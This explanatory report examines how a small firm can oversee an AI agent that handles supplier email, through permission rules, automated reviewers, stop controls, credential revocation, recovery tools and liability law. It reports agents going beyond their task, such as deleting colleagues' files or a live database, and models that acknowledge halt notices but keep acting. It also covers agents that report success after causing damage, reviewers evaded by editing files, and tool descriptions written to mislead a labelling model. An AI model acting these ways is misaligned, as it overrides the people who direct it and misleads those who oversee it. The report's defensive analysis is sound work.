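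If the clerk types "sort out Northgate", Sapien will write loose rules, because the request could cover almost anything. Sapien also doesn't decide whether a permitted action is serious enough to need a person's approval. Tiffany and colleagues suggest adding a separate confirmation rule for irreversible or high-stakes actions, since a request doesn't show how much risk the user will accept.

### Rules about consequences

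Few clerks could write rules about the arguments passed to a tool, and most would find it easier to say "never delete anything" or "ask before you spend money". Software then has to work out which tools delete things or spend money.

Yan, whose participants mostly chose "ask" when they wrote such rules, also built a program that sits between the agent and a connector and applies the rules. When the connector lists its tools, the program uses Claude Sonnet 5 to read each tool's name, description and inputs, and then label what the tool can do, how sensitive its data is and whether it affects other people. If a tool has several labels, the strictest matching rule applies, so a tool that pays an invoice and emails a receipt would need to satisfy the rules for both spending and sending.

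Three people classified 120 tools by hand to check the model's labels. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the instructions and the other 100 as a test. The model's full set of action labels matched the human labels for 69.0% of the test tools. The model identified the main action for 90.0%, so many of its errors concerned a tool's secondary effects. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model would probably do better on a typical set.

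Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Misses didn't fall further because the model was usually confident when it was wrong. Yan concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

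Even a correct label covers the tool and not the particular call, so it has the same weakness as a scope.

A tool's description is weak evidence of what it does. The connector's developer writes it, and nobody checks it centrally. A malicious developer could name a tool `tidy_folder` when it deletes files, or write a description that tells the labelling model to mark the tool as harmless. Yan tested only ordinary descriptions, so the 14% doesn't include such deception. An accurate label can also become wrong after the tool is updated. A small firm can avoid much of this by having someone sort the few dozen tools its agent uses and by blocking new or changed tools until that person has looked at them.

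### How Claude's Auto mode reviews an action

Standing rules can't anticipate every action, so some products have a second model judge each action as it comes up. Anthropic's Auto mode, which can let Claude send email without asking, is the best documented. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In Claude Code it is now the built-in starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

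In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes how the Claude Code version worked in March:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without review. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, unless a rule is so broad that it would let the agent run any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review.
3. Every other action goes to the reviewer, a separate model that first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
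4. If the quick check flags the action, the reviewer reasons about it at more length. It considers more than 20 rules about what to block, a few exceptions, and whether the user authorised this action.
5. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, which could lead the reviewer to approve something it shouldn't, and the results of earlier calls, which could contain an attacker's instructions.

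This protection limits what the reviewer can check. Suppose the clerk types "deal with this morning's supplier queries", and the agent tries to send Northgate a promise to pay €840 on Friday. A reviewer designed this way would see the clerk's request and the outgoing email, but not Northgate's message or the invoice. It could object that nobody authorised a promise of payment, but it couldn't tell whether €840 was the right amount.

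### How often the reviewer is wrong

In Anthropic's March figures for coding actions, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

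In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

The automated reviewer did better when the danger was obvious. In Anthropic's August test, Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the paid testers blocked 13.6%.

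Independent researchers found much higher error rates when the limits of a task were unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine technical work such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each request has a clear aim but leaves out an important detail, such as whose files the agent may delete. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the task's limits (95% confidence interval 73.8–87.4%).

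Part of the problem was that 36.8% of actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which never reached the reviewer. An agent that couldn't delete something with the usual command could sometimes get the same result by editing a file. Even among the actions it did review, Auto mode missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the proper ones. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different work.

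In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The reviewers missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in OpenAI's Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. They blocked improper actions at about the same rate as proper ones, so the researchers found no clear sign that the reviewers could distinguish the two on these tasks.

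The reviewers were only partly to blame, because 132 of the 143 improper actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old test files for a range of job tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't said so. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved.

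When Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to the requests, the reviewers missed only 8–26% of the same actions and wrongly blocked fewer proper ones. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, the agents attempted no out-of-scope actions. The researchers took the added limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete, which an office's instructions rarely are. But the result agrees with Qu and colleagues' finding that agents overreach less when the request states the limits. It also suggests that stating them may prevent more overreach than any reviewer would catch.

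### What a miss rate means over 1,000 actions

A miss rate applies only to improper actions, so the number missed depends on how common those actions are. Suppose the clerk's agent takes 1,000 actions and the reviewer checks them all. If 1% are improper, there are 10 improper actions and 990 proper ones.

| Error rates from | Improper actions that run | Proper actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 10 | 0 |
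| Anthropic's March test (17% missed, 0.4% wrongly blocked) | 1.7 | 4 |
| AmPermBench, reviewed actions only (70.3% and 31.9%) | 7 | 316 |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code with limits stated (8% and 2%) | 0.8 | 20 |

If the clerk's agent wrote 40 replies to suppliers a day, it would take 25 working days to reach 1,000 actions. At Anthropic's rates, one or two improper replies would go out in that time. If 5% of the replies were improper, the same reviewer, with the same miss rate, would let through eight or nine.

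The balance also changes when improper actions are very rare. If only one action in 1,000 were improper, Anthropic's rates would produce about four wrong blocks per 1,000 actions, and about five of every six blocks would be mistakes. A clerk who looked into every block might soon start to ignore them.

All of these rates come from coding and technical work. Nobody has published comparable figures for an agent that answers suppliers, so the table shows how to do the calculation, not what rates the clerk should expect.

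### The case for and against a reviewer

In Anthropic's August test, the automated reviewer in Auto mode had a steady blocking rate however long the session lasted, unlike the paid testers. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto mode. But users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so the difference may have other causes.

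An automated reviewer can also save the clerk's attention for difficult cases. At Anthropic's March rates, it would block about 12 in 1,000 actions if 1% were improper, which is few enough for the clerk to read properly. But Auto mode normally returns a blocked action to the agent, so the clerk benefits only if the product also shows them what was blocked.

The main objection is that the reviewer and the agent can lack the same information. If the clerk never mentioned that a colleague handles Northgate's disputes, neither model can take that into account. A better reviewer may not help. When Yang and colleagues substituted stronger models, Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more of the actions they should have blocked. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer the detailed review questions and the software treats a refusal as a block.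 Wrong blocks in a separate set of 224 proper actions rose from 23 to 134.

Users also can't easily find out why a reviewer allowed something. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and medium-risk, but still approved 16 of them. The reasons it recorded were mostly that the action was small or reversible. A firm may want to forbid such actions, however small, but it would learn of these exceptions only by studying the reviewer's records.

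The reviewer may also approve an action whose effects neither it nor any person has examined. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that Auto mode allowed because they were exactly what the user had requested. One deployed a project but also overwrote its source code, and the other updated a database but also deleted three tables. Something similar could happen if the clerk asked the agent to run the month-end macro in the invoice spreadsheet, not knowing that a former colleague had set it to email every supplier a statement.

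*Shall We Approve?* proposes running the command in an isolated copy first and giving the reviewer a short report of what changed. In the database case, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was enough to justify blocking the command. A firm could test the macro the same way on a copy of the spreadsheet, as long as the copy can't send real email.

These weaknesses matter less if the reviewer can only make the firm's rules stricter. It could stop an action that the rules allow and refer it to the clerk, but it couldn't release an email that the rules hold for approval. If it missed something, the firm would be no worse off than with the rules alone. Claude Code already lets an organisation add rules that its reviewer must never override, even at a user's request. The clerk's firm could sensibly start with a rule on changes to a supplier's bank details.

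## Can a person stop the agent or undo what it did?

Standing rules, approval gates and automated reviewers all work before an action runs, and some improper actions will get past them. Suppose the clerk notices at 10:05 that the agent has been emailing suppliers promises of payment since 10:00. The clerk can tell the model to stop, halt the software that runs it, revoke the agent's credential, or try to reverse what the agent has done. People may call any of these "stopping the agent", but they act on different parts of the system.

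| Operation | What it acts on | How long it takes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to stop | The model's next action | Until the model reads the message | The model carries on, or reads the message too late |
| Halt the software | The loop that runs the model's tool calls | Usually seconds, if the clerk can reach the control | A call already sent still completes, and other software keeps running |
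| Revoke the credential | Access to the account | Seconds to an hour or so, depending on the service | An access token outlives the grant, or the agent has another way in |
| Reverse the effects | Emails, files and records | Minutes to days | Someone has already read, copied or acted on them |

### Asking the model to stop

A typed "stop" reaches the model as ordinary text, and the software may not deliver it until the current step ends. The model may then continue anyway.

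Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to run a routine server check and issued a halt notice after their first or second command. When the notice arrived as a message in the conversation, the models acknowledged it in all 20 runs but never stopped. They ran about two and a half more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. When the notice appeared in a command's output instead, they neither acknowledged it nor stopped in any of 20 runs.

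Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved differently, stopping in 16 of 20 runs of the same task, even with the notice in a command's output. In a further test of six models with simulated tools, Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs. The other five, which included the more recent Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of 100 runs combined, and none stopped in more than 5 of its 20.

Most of these notices came from a tool, not from the user. An agent has good reason to disregard such text, because if it obeyed every "stop" it read, any supplier could switch it off by email. The 28 in 120 is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would obey the clerk. The notices placed in the conversation are closer to an instruction from the clerk, but Munirathinam tried them only on two models that are now old. Current agents may do much better, but the clerk still shouldn't depend on an agent obeying a request to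 stop.

The clerk may want to redirect the agent instead, for example by typing "only answer Northgate" halfway through the job. Zou, Miao and colleagues tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), using six models and 165 web tasks. They added or corrected information when the agent was about 60% of the way through a task. When they added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks and the weakest completed about 23%. Some of those failures were probably ordinary mistakes unrelated to the interruption. Still, when an agent has already done something wrong, it is safer to halt it, check its work and start again with new instructions.

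### Halting the software

The surrounding software can stop an agent without the model's cooperation, because no tool call runs unless the software runs it. Munirathinam added a small program that checked each tool result for the halt notice and ended the loop if it was there. The program stopped all 120 runs with no further actions, while in the 120 runs without it, the models took 195 further actions after the notice. It also never stopped any of the 60 runs that had no notice. The perfect score is unsurprising, since the program gives the model no choice.

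A stop button that works this way is much better than a typed request, but it stops only the loop it controls. If the software has already asked Gmail to send a message, closing the program won't recall it. An agent may also run on the vendor's servers, so closing the browser tab or shutting the laptop may not stop it. If the clerk's agent has passed a task to a payments agent, the payments agent runs in its own loop and needs its own stop button.

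### Control from outside the conversation

In many publicly recorded cases, people could not stop a system through the means they used to instruct it. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) selected 695 of 3,754 records from two AI incident databases, keeping those in which the failure arose between an agent and the people using or encountering it. They sorted these into 12 kinds of failure, four of which concern stopping or repairing.

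| Failure | All incidents (695) | Person involved at each step (453) | Agent led the work (242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| People could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it in time | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo or properly remedy the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |

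One incident can count in several rows, so the rows don't add up to a total. The researchers also define an agent broadly enough to include chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot. Their counts cover only what people reported publicly between 2016 and 2026, so they don't measure how often a working agent fails in these ways.

When an agent takes many actions between human checks, the damage can be complete before anyone sees it. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. A stop button would have been little use in that time, but a credential without permission to delete would have prevented the deletion.

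Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation, though the researchers don't count these cases. A man in Germany could not use his phone to silence an Alexa speaker that was playing loud music in his empty flat at two in the morning. The music stopped when the police went in and unplugged the speaker. Summer Yue stopped her agent by ending its process on her computer, but by then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

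Stopping a system also doesn't stop the actions it has already started. An Australian telecoms company's software kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and the technicians already on the road kept driving. In another case, an attacker got instructions into a trading agent's queue, and nobody saw them until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet. An office agent can also have a queue, such as emails scheduled for the afternoon, so the clerk needs to know where to find it.

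### Withdrawing access, and the delay

Stopping a program leaves its credential valid. The program may start again on a schedule, and any other software with the same credential can keep using it. Revoking the credential ends access in both cases.

To do this in a Google account, the clerk opens the list of linked apps, selects the agent under "Access to your Google Account" and chooses "Remove access". Google warns that one app can have several kinds of link. Removing the "Sign in with Google" link stops automatic sign-in to the app, which is separate from the app's access to the mailbox. Uninstalling the agent may not be enough, because its software has to notify Google that its tokens are no longer needed.

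Google says an app can't access the account after the user removes its access, but doesn't say how quickly this takes effect. The standard for cancelling tokens, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), allows some delay. It requires authorisation servers to support cancelling refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support cancelling access tokens. If a server can't cancel access tokens, cancelling the refresh token stops the app from getting new access tokens, but its current one keeps working.

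The delay depends on how the service checks a token. Some services check it with the authorisation server at every call, so they can refuse a cancelled token straight away. Others accept self-contained tokens, which carry all the information needed to check them, so a cancelled token may still work. *Revoking Access*, a guide for developers, explains that if the service shares no information with other systems, the only option is to block renewals and wait for existing tokens to expire. If a one-hour token was issued at 10:00 and a clerk withdrew access at 10:06, the token could still work until 11:00.

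Even a service that checks for cancelled tokens may accept one for a short time if it reuses the result of an earlier check. PubNub's *Why does revoking access not work immediately* describes a delay of up to a minute, because the company's servers store valid tokens in memory for 60 seconds. An agent could send several emails in that time.

Some access can survive the withdrawal altogether:

- The server may cancel an access token but leave the refresh token in place.
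- A second agent's token, obtained through token exchange, may keep working. IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft and not a standard, proposes a single request that would cancel all of a user's tokens at one service.
- Browser sessions and passwords stay valid until the clerk ends all open sessions and changes the password.

Withdrawing access doesn't retrieve data that has already been copied, either. Google tells users that they may have to ask an app's developer to delete it. In one incident that Wang and colleagues describe, Microsoft Copilot could still return stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them.

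### Staging changes before they become real

A person can undo an agent's action only if the earlier state was saved. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused harm.

Among the cases of harm or attack where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. In 68% of the cases where they could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing was wrong. An agent's statement that a job went well is therefore poor evidence that nothing needs to be undone.

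Problems with user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often called "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"). In 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. A few reports involved both, but in most of the 105, nobody reviewed the action. Reports could have several causes. Of all 290, the researchers found a fault in the model in 168 and in the surrounding software in 218.

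Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until a person accepts them. If the clerk's agent ran a script to tidy a folder of invoices, and the script also deleted last year's invoices, the deletion would not take effect until a person accepted it.

1. YoloFS records the changes in a separate area. The agent sees the folder as if last year's invoices had gone, but the original files are still there.
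2. After the command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and lists every file that the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent recognises the deletion as a mistake, it can return to the previous snapshot and try another way.
3. If the script tries to read a protected file, such as a list of passwords, YoloFS blocks it and asks the clerk. No snapshot can undo the reading of a secret, so this decision has to come first. If the clerk doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses.
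4. At the end, the clerk reviews the overall changes and either commits them, which alters the real files, or discards them. The agent can do neither.

The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command damaged files. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the task, such as when a script copied a project to a new location and then deleted the original. YoloFS still held those changes so that a person could reject them.

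No real users took part, so the test doesn't show how many people would have rejected them. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved many unsafe requests even with the relevant facts on the screen, and a long list of changed files may be no easier to judge. The test projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a missing file easy to notice.

YoloFS didn't hinder ordinary work. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded in 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it, and it needed the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. OpenAI's Codex completed every task without YoloFS and also needed the user 0.4 times per task.

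YoloFS protects only files on the Linux computer where it runs. It can't hold back an email that a script sends, and it doesn't cover a folder in Google Drive.

### What the clerk can get back from mail and shared files

Online office services have ways to recover from mistakes, designed mainly for people. The table covers the most useful ones for the clerk.

| What the agent did | How the clerk can recover | Where recovery ends |
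|---|---|---|
| Sent an email | Gmail's Undo Send can hold a message for up to 30 seconds | After the delay, Gmail can't take the message back |
| Deleted an email or file | Gmail and Google Drive normally keep deleted items in the bin for 30 days | Someone empties the bin, or software deletes the item permanently |
| Changed a shared spreadsheet | Version history shows earlier versions and can restore them | A colleague may already have paid an invoice because of the change |
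| Shared a file with an outsider | The clerk can remove that person's access | The outsider keeps any copy they made |

Undo Send is a feature of Gmail's own interface, so an email that an agent sends through a connector probably leaves at once. A firm that wants a delay has to build one, for instance by having the release service hold each approved message for ten minutes. Outlook can recall some messages, but only those sent to people in the same organisation, so it can't recall an email to a supplier.

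The agent's permissions also affect whether the clerk can recover a deleted email. Software with the `gmail.modify` scope can move a message to the bin but can't delete it permanently, while software with full mailbox access can do both. With the narrower scope, the clerk has about a month to notice a wrong deletion and restore the message from the bin.

If the agent changed three cells in a shared spreadsheet at ten o'clock and colleagues have worked in it since, restoring the 9:59 version from the version history removes their work from the current file too. The clerk should instead copy the three old values into the current file.

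None of these tools can undo a disclosure once someone has read the information. If the agent shared the invoice folder with Northgate at 10:02 and the clerk withdrew access at 10:20, Northgate's staff had 18 minutes to see what other suppliers charge. A log may show whether anyone opened the files, but not whether they photographed the screen. The firm can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but it has no similar remedy for leaked price agreements.

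A mistaken promise is slightly different because the firm can correct it. The correction doesn't erase the first email, but it may prevent most of the harm if it arrives before Northgate has relied on the promise.

### A stop-and-recover sequence for the clerk's firm

The firm should write the sequence down and practise it with a harmless task, such as labelling old newsletters. Pressing stop partway through will show how many more actions the agent takes and whether the control works from a phone. At 10:05 on the bad morning, the clerk would then do the following:

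1. **Halt the software.** Use the stop button, and if another action appears, end the program on the computer or service where it runs. This comes first because it usually takes seconds, and every further email makes the recovery harder. The clerk shouldn't spend time arguing with the model.
2. **Remove the agent's access.** Withdraw the grant, and if the agent used a browser or password, end the open sessions and change the password. This takes longer than halting the software, but it also deals with a program that restarts.
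3. **Hold work that has already moved on.** Cancel scheduled emails, stop any second agent and ask the colleague who pays approved invoices to wait. Removing the first agent's access doesn't affect any of these. If a payment is due within minutes, a second person should do this while the clerk does the first two steps.
4. **Close anything still open to outsiders.** Note who has access to each shared file, then remove anyone the agent added. Turn off any mail filter or forwarding rule it created. Outsiders may be reading the files, and the filter may be hiding their replies.
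5. **Save the record.** Export the agent's log and keep copies of the sent messages and the altered files. The clerk needs these to find every change, and repairs can make the changes harder to trace.
6. **Tell the people affected.** Phone Northgate on a number the firm already has and say which message was wrong. This comes before repairing the firm's own files because Northgate could act on the promise today, while a deleted email will normally stay in the bin for weeks. The firm may also have a duty to report the incident.
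7. **Restore emails and files.** Work from the saved record, not from the agent's account of what it did, and keep the changes that colleagues have made since.
8. **Check again after the last access token should have expired.** With one-hour tokens, that means looking for new activity shortly after 11:06. If there is none, the firm can decide whether to reconnect the agent, this time without the permission that let it send the emails.

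## Who is responsible, and what must an organisation put in place?

The clerk has phoned Northgate to say that the promise of payment on Friday was a mistake. Northgate may answer that it has the promise in writing, from the clerk's own address, and has already released the next delivery because of it. Replying that no person approved the email probably won't help the firm, because courts have so far tended to treat software as a tool of whoever uses it. The details depend on the country, and most of the law below is American or European.

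### Why Northgate may rely on the email

Agency law covers people and companies that act for others. US judges often follow the American Law Institute's summary of it, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which distinguishes actual from apparent authority. Someone has actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the principal (the person or company they act for) has told or shown them, that the principal wants them to take the action. They have apparent authority if something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe they have authority.

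Suppose the firm hires a temporary worker, gives them the accounts mailbox and tells them never to promise a payment date. The worker promises Northgate that it will be paid on Friday. The worker had no actual authority to promise this. But the firm put them in a job where people routinely give payment dates, and Northgate didn't know about the instruction, so the worker probably had apparent authority, which would bind the firm to the promise.

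An AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense. The *Restatement* requires an agent to be a person, which can include a company, and treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A program can't owe its principal loyalty or pay damages. The firm is likely to end up in the same position anyway, with fewer legal steps, because the email is the firm's own message, sent with its own tool from an address it gave to suppliers. Northgate can't see a rule that limits the AI to drafting, just as it couldn't see the instruction to the temporary worker.

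Northgate can still rely on the email only if it is reasonable to do so. A promise to pay €840 on Friday is plausible from an accounts clerk's address, but if the email promised €84,000 for the same invoice, Northgate ought to check with the firm. The firm can also tell suppliers in advance that, for instance, it agrees to new prices only in a signed order. A notice at the bottom of each email would be less effective, since few people read such notices.

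The firm's response also affects its liability. If it learns of the promise and keeps the goods that Northgate released in return, a court may find that it ratified the promise, meaning it accepted the promise after the fact. If it knows that Northgate is relying on a mistake and stays silent, it may have to cover the loss. The firm therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to make the early phone call.

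### Contracts that no person read

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), software can form a contract for the party using it even if no individual knew of or reviewed the terms. Every US state except New York has adopted this model law, and New York has its own statute. In their comments, the drafters compared such software to any other tool, whose user is responsible for the results. They also anticipated programs that would act autonomously and left courts room to adapt.

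The Act's rule on errors protects a person who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's automated system. If Northgate's owner types 100 boxes instead of 10 into a supplier's system, and the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error, the owner can cancel, as long as they report it promptly, follow any reasonable instructions for returning the goods and haven't benefited from them. If a firm's own agent mistakenly orders 100 boxes, the firm has to rely on its contract and the ordinary law of mistake, which helps mainly when the other side caused the error or should have noticed it.

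When software makes a deal, courts have to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led two parties' programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer on the winning side knew when writing the program, and let the trades stand. That reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote a rule that produced the particular promise it made.

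The best-known case about a conversational system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told a customer that they could claim a bereavement discount after buying the ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot also only gave information, and a firm would find it even harder to deny that a message was its own if an agent had sent it from an employee's email account.

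In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court in July 2024 let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, had acted as a legal agent of the employers using it. The alleged agent was the company, not its software. The court did not decide whether the claim was correct.

### When a website objects to the agent

Agents also act on other companies' websites. Suppose the clerk lets the agent log in to Northgate's customer website to download statements, but the website's terms forbid automated tools. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the main US dispute over whether a user's permission is enough when the website's owner has refused it.

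Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in Amazon's store. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating. The user's own browser makes every request to Amazon. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it.

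Precedent seemed to favour Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 ruling against the company Power Ventures. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could revoke an outside company's access even though users had shared their passwords with it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the trial court took the same view of Perplexity in March 2026, issuing a temporary ban on the ground that Amazon hadn't authorised the access, whatever its customers had allowed.

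On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. On 10 September the court rejected a further request from Amazon and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

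A user's permission was therefore enough to defeat this hacking claim at an early stage, but it doesn't give agents a general right of access. At the hearing, one judge had compared the arrangement to a user handing Perplexity a key and Perplexity going in, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. The court rejected that comparison because of how Comet works. If the vendor's own servers contacted the website, as they may with an agent that runs in the cloud, a court could decide the other way. The court also left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, and allowed Amazon to keep restricting access through its terms of service.

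Amazon has since turned to those terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, from its store. Amazon argues that an agent should identify itself and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps are meant to do with restaurants. It also objects that Muse appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says the assistant can't see them.

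A contract claim can succeed where a hacking claim fails. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ, a data company that won an appeal ruling that collecting public LinkedIn pages was not unauthorised access. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

This matters more to the clerk's firm than the hacking law does, because the firm itself accepted Northgate's terms. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what legal position users are in if the software company is not the one gaining access. Courts haven't answered that yet. The firm can avoid the problem by asking Northgate whether the firm's agent may use the website, and getting the answer in writing.

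### What the EU requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. It obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
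- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Amendments that the EU agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

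An ordinary email assistant is usually outside Article 14. The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and border control, but not answering suppliers' emails. But if a manager asks the same agent to rank the job applications in the mailbox, the firm may be operating a high-risk system. It may also take on the provider's duties, because it has used a general tool for a purpose that its maker didn't intend.

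Even where Article 14 applies, it mainly concerns what a system lets people do. A stop button can meet the design requirement and still be useless to a clerk with 200 emails waiting.

### A professional duty to check

Some professions have rules on checking AI drafts, whatever the software's legal category. In *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), the American Bar Association advises lawyers that they may not rely on generative AI output without an appropriate degree of independent verification or review, which depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool's summaries by reading a sample of contracts in full may not have to read every contract it later summarises. The opinion also applies lawyers' existing duties to supervise staff and protect clients' confidences.

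The opinion interprets model rules, but each US state sets its own binding rules. It doesn't apply to an accounts clerk, but its approach would suit the firm. The clerk could skim a reply that only confirms receipt of an invoice, and check every promise of payment against the firm's records.

### Could the firm recover its loss from the developer?

A firm that has to honour a mistaken promise may want the agent's vendor to pay, but the contract may prevent this. The law firm Bristows warns in *Agentic AI* that customers may have very little recourse against their suppliers if an agent goes wrong. The firm's owner should read the limits on the vendor's liability before connecting the mailbox to the agent.

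Some members of the US Congress want to shift more of the cost to developers. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would require the companies that build the most advanced models to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A later discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, to help outsiders sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

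Neither is law, and both could change a lot. They also seem to focus on outsiders whom a model harms, so they might help Northgate more than the firm that chose to use the agent. Even if Northgate could sue a developer, that wouldn't settle whether the firm owes the money it promised.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost personal data. A business that loses money because an AI agent sent an unwise email cannot claim compensation under it.

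### Procedures for a small firm

The firm will therefore bear most of the cost of its agent's mistakes, at least at first. It can reduce that cost with a few procedures that don't require a compliance department.

- Name one person who owns the agent. The owner decides what access it has and can switch it off. Otherwise the clerk may assume that the IT contractor is watching the permissions while the contractor assumes that the clerk is. The owner also needs a deputy, because agents keep working during holidays.
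- Keep an inventory of grants. For each connection, the firm should write down who approved it, which account and permissions it covers, what it is for and when it ends. Nobody can withdraw access that everyone has forgotten, and a clerk who leaves the firm may leave a working connection behind.
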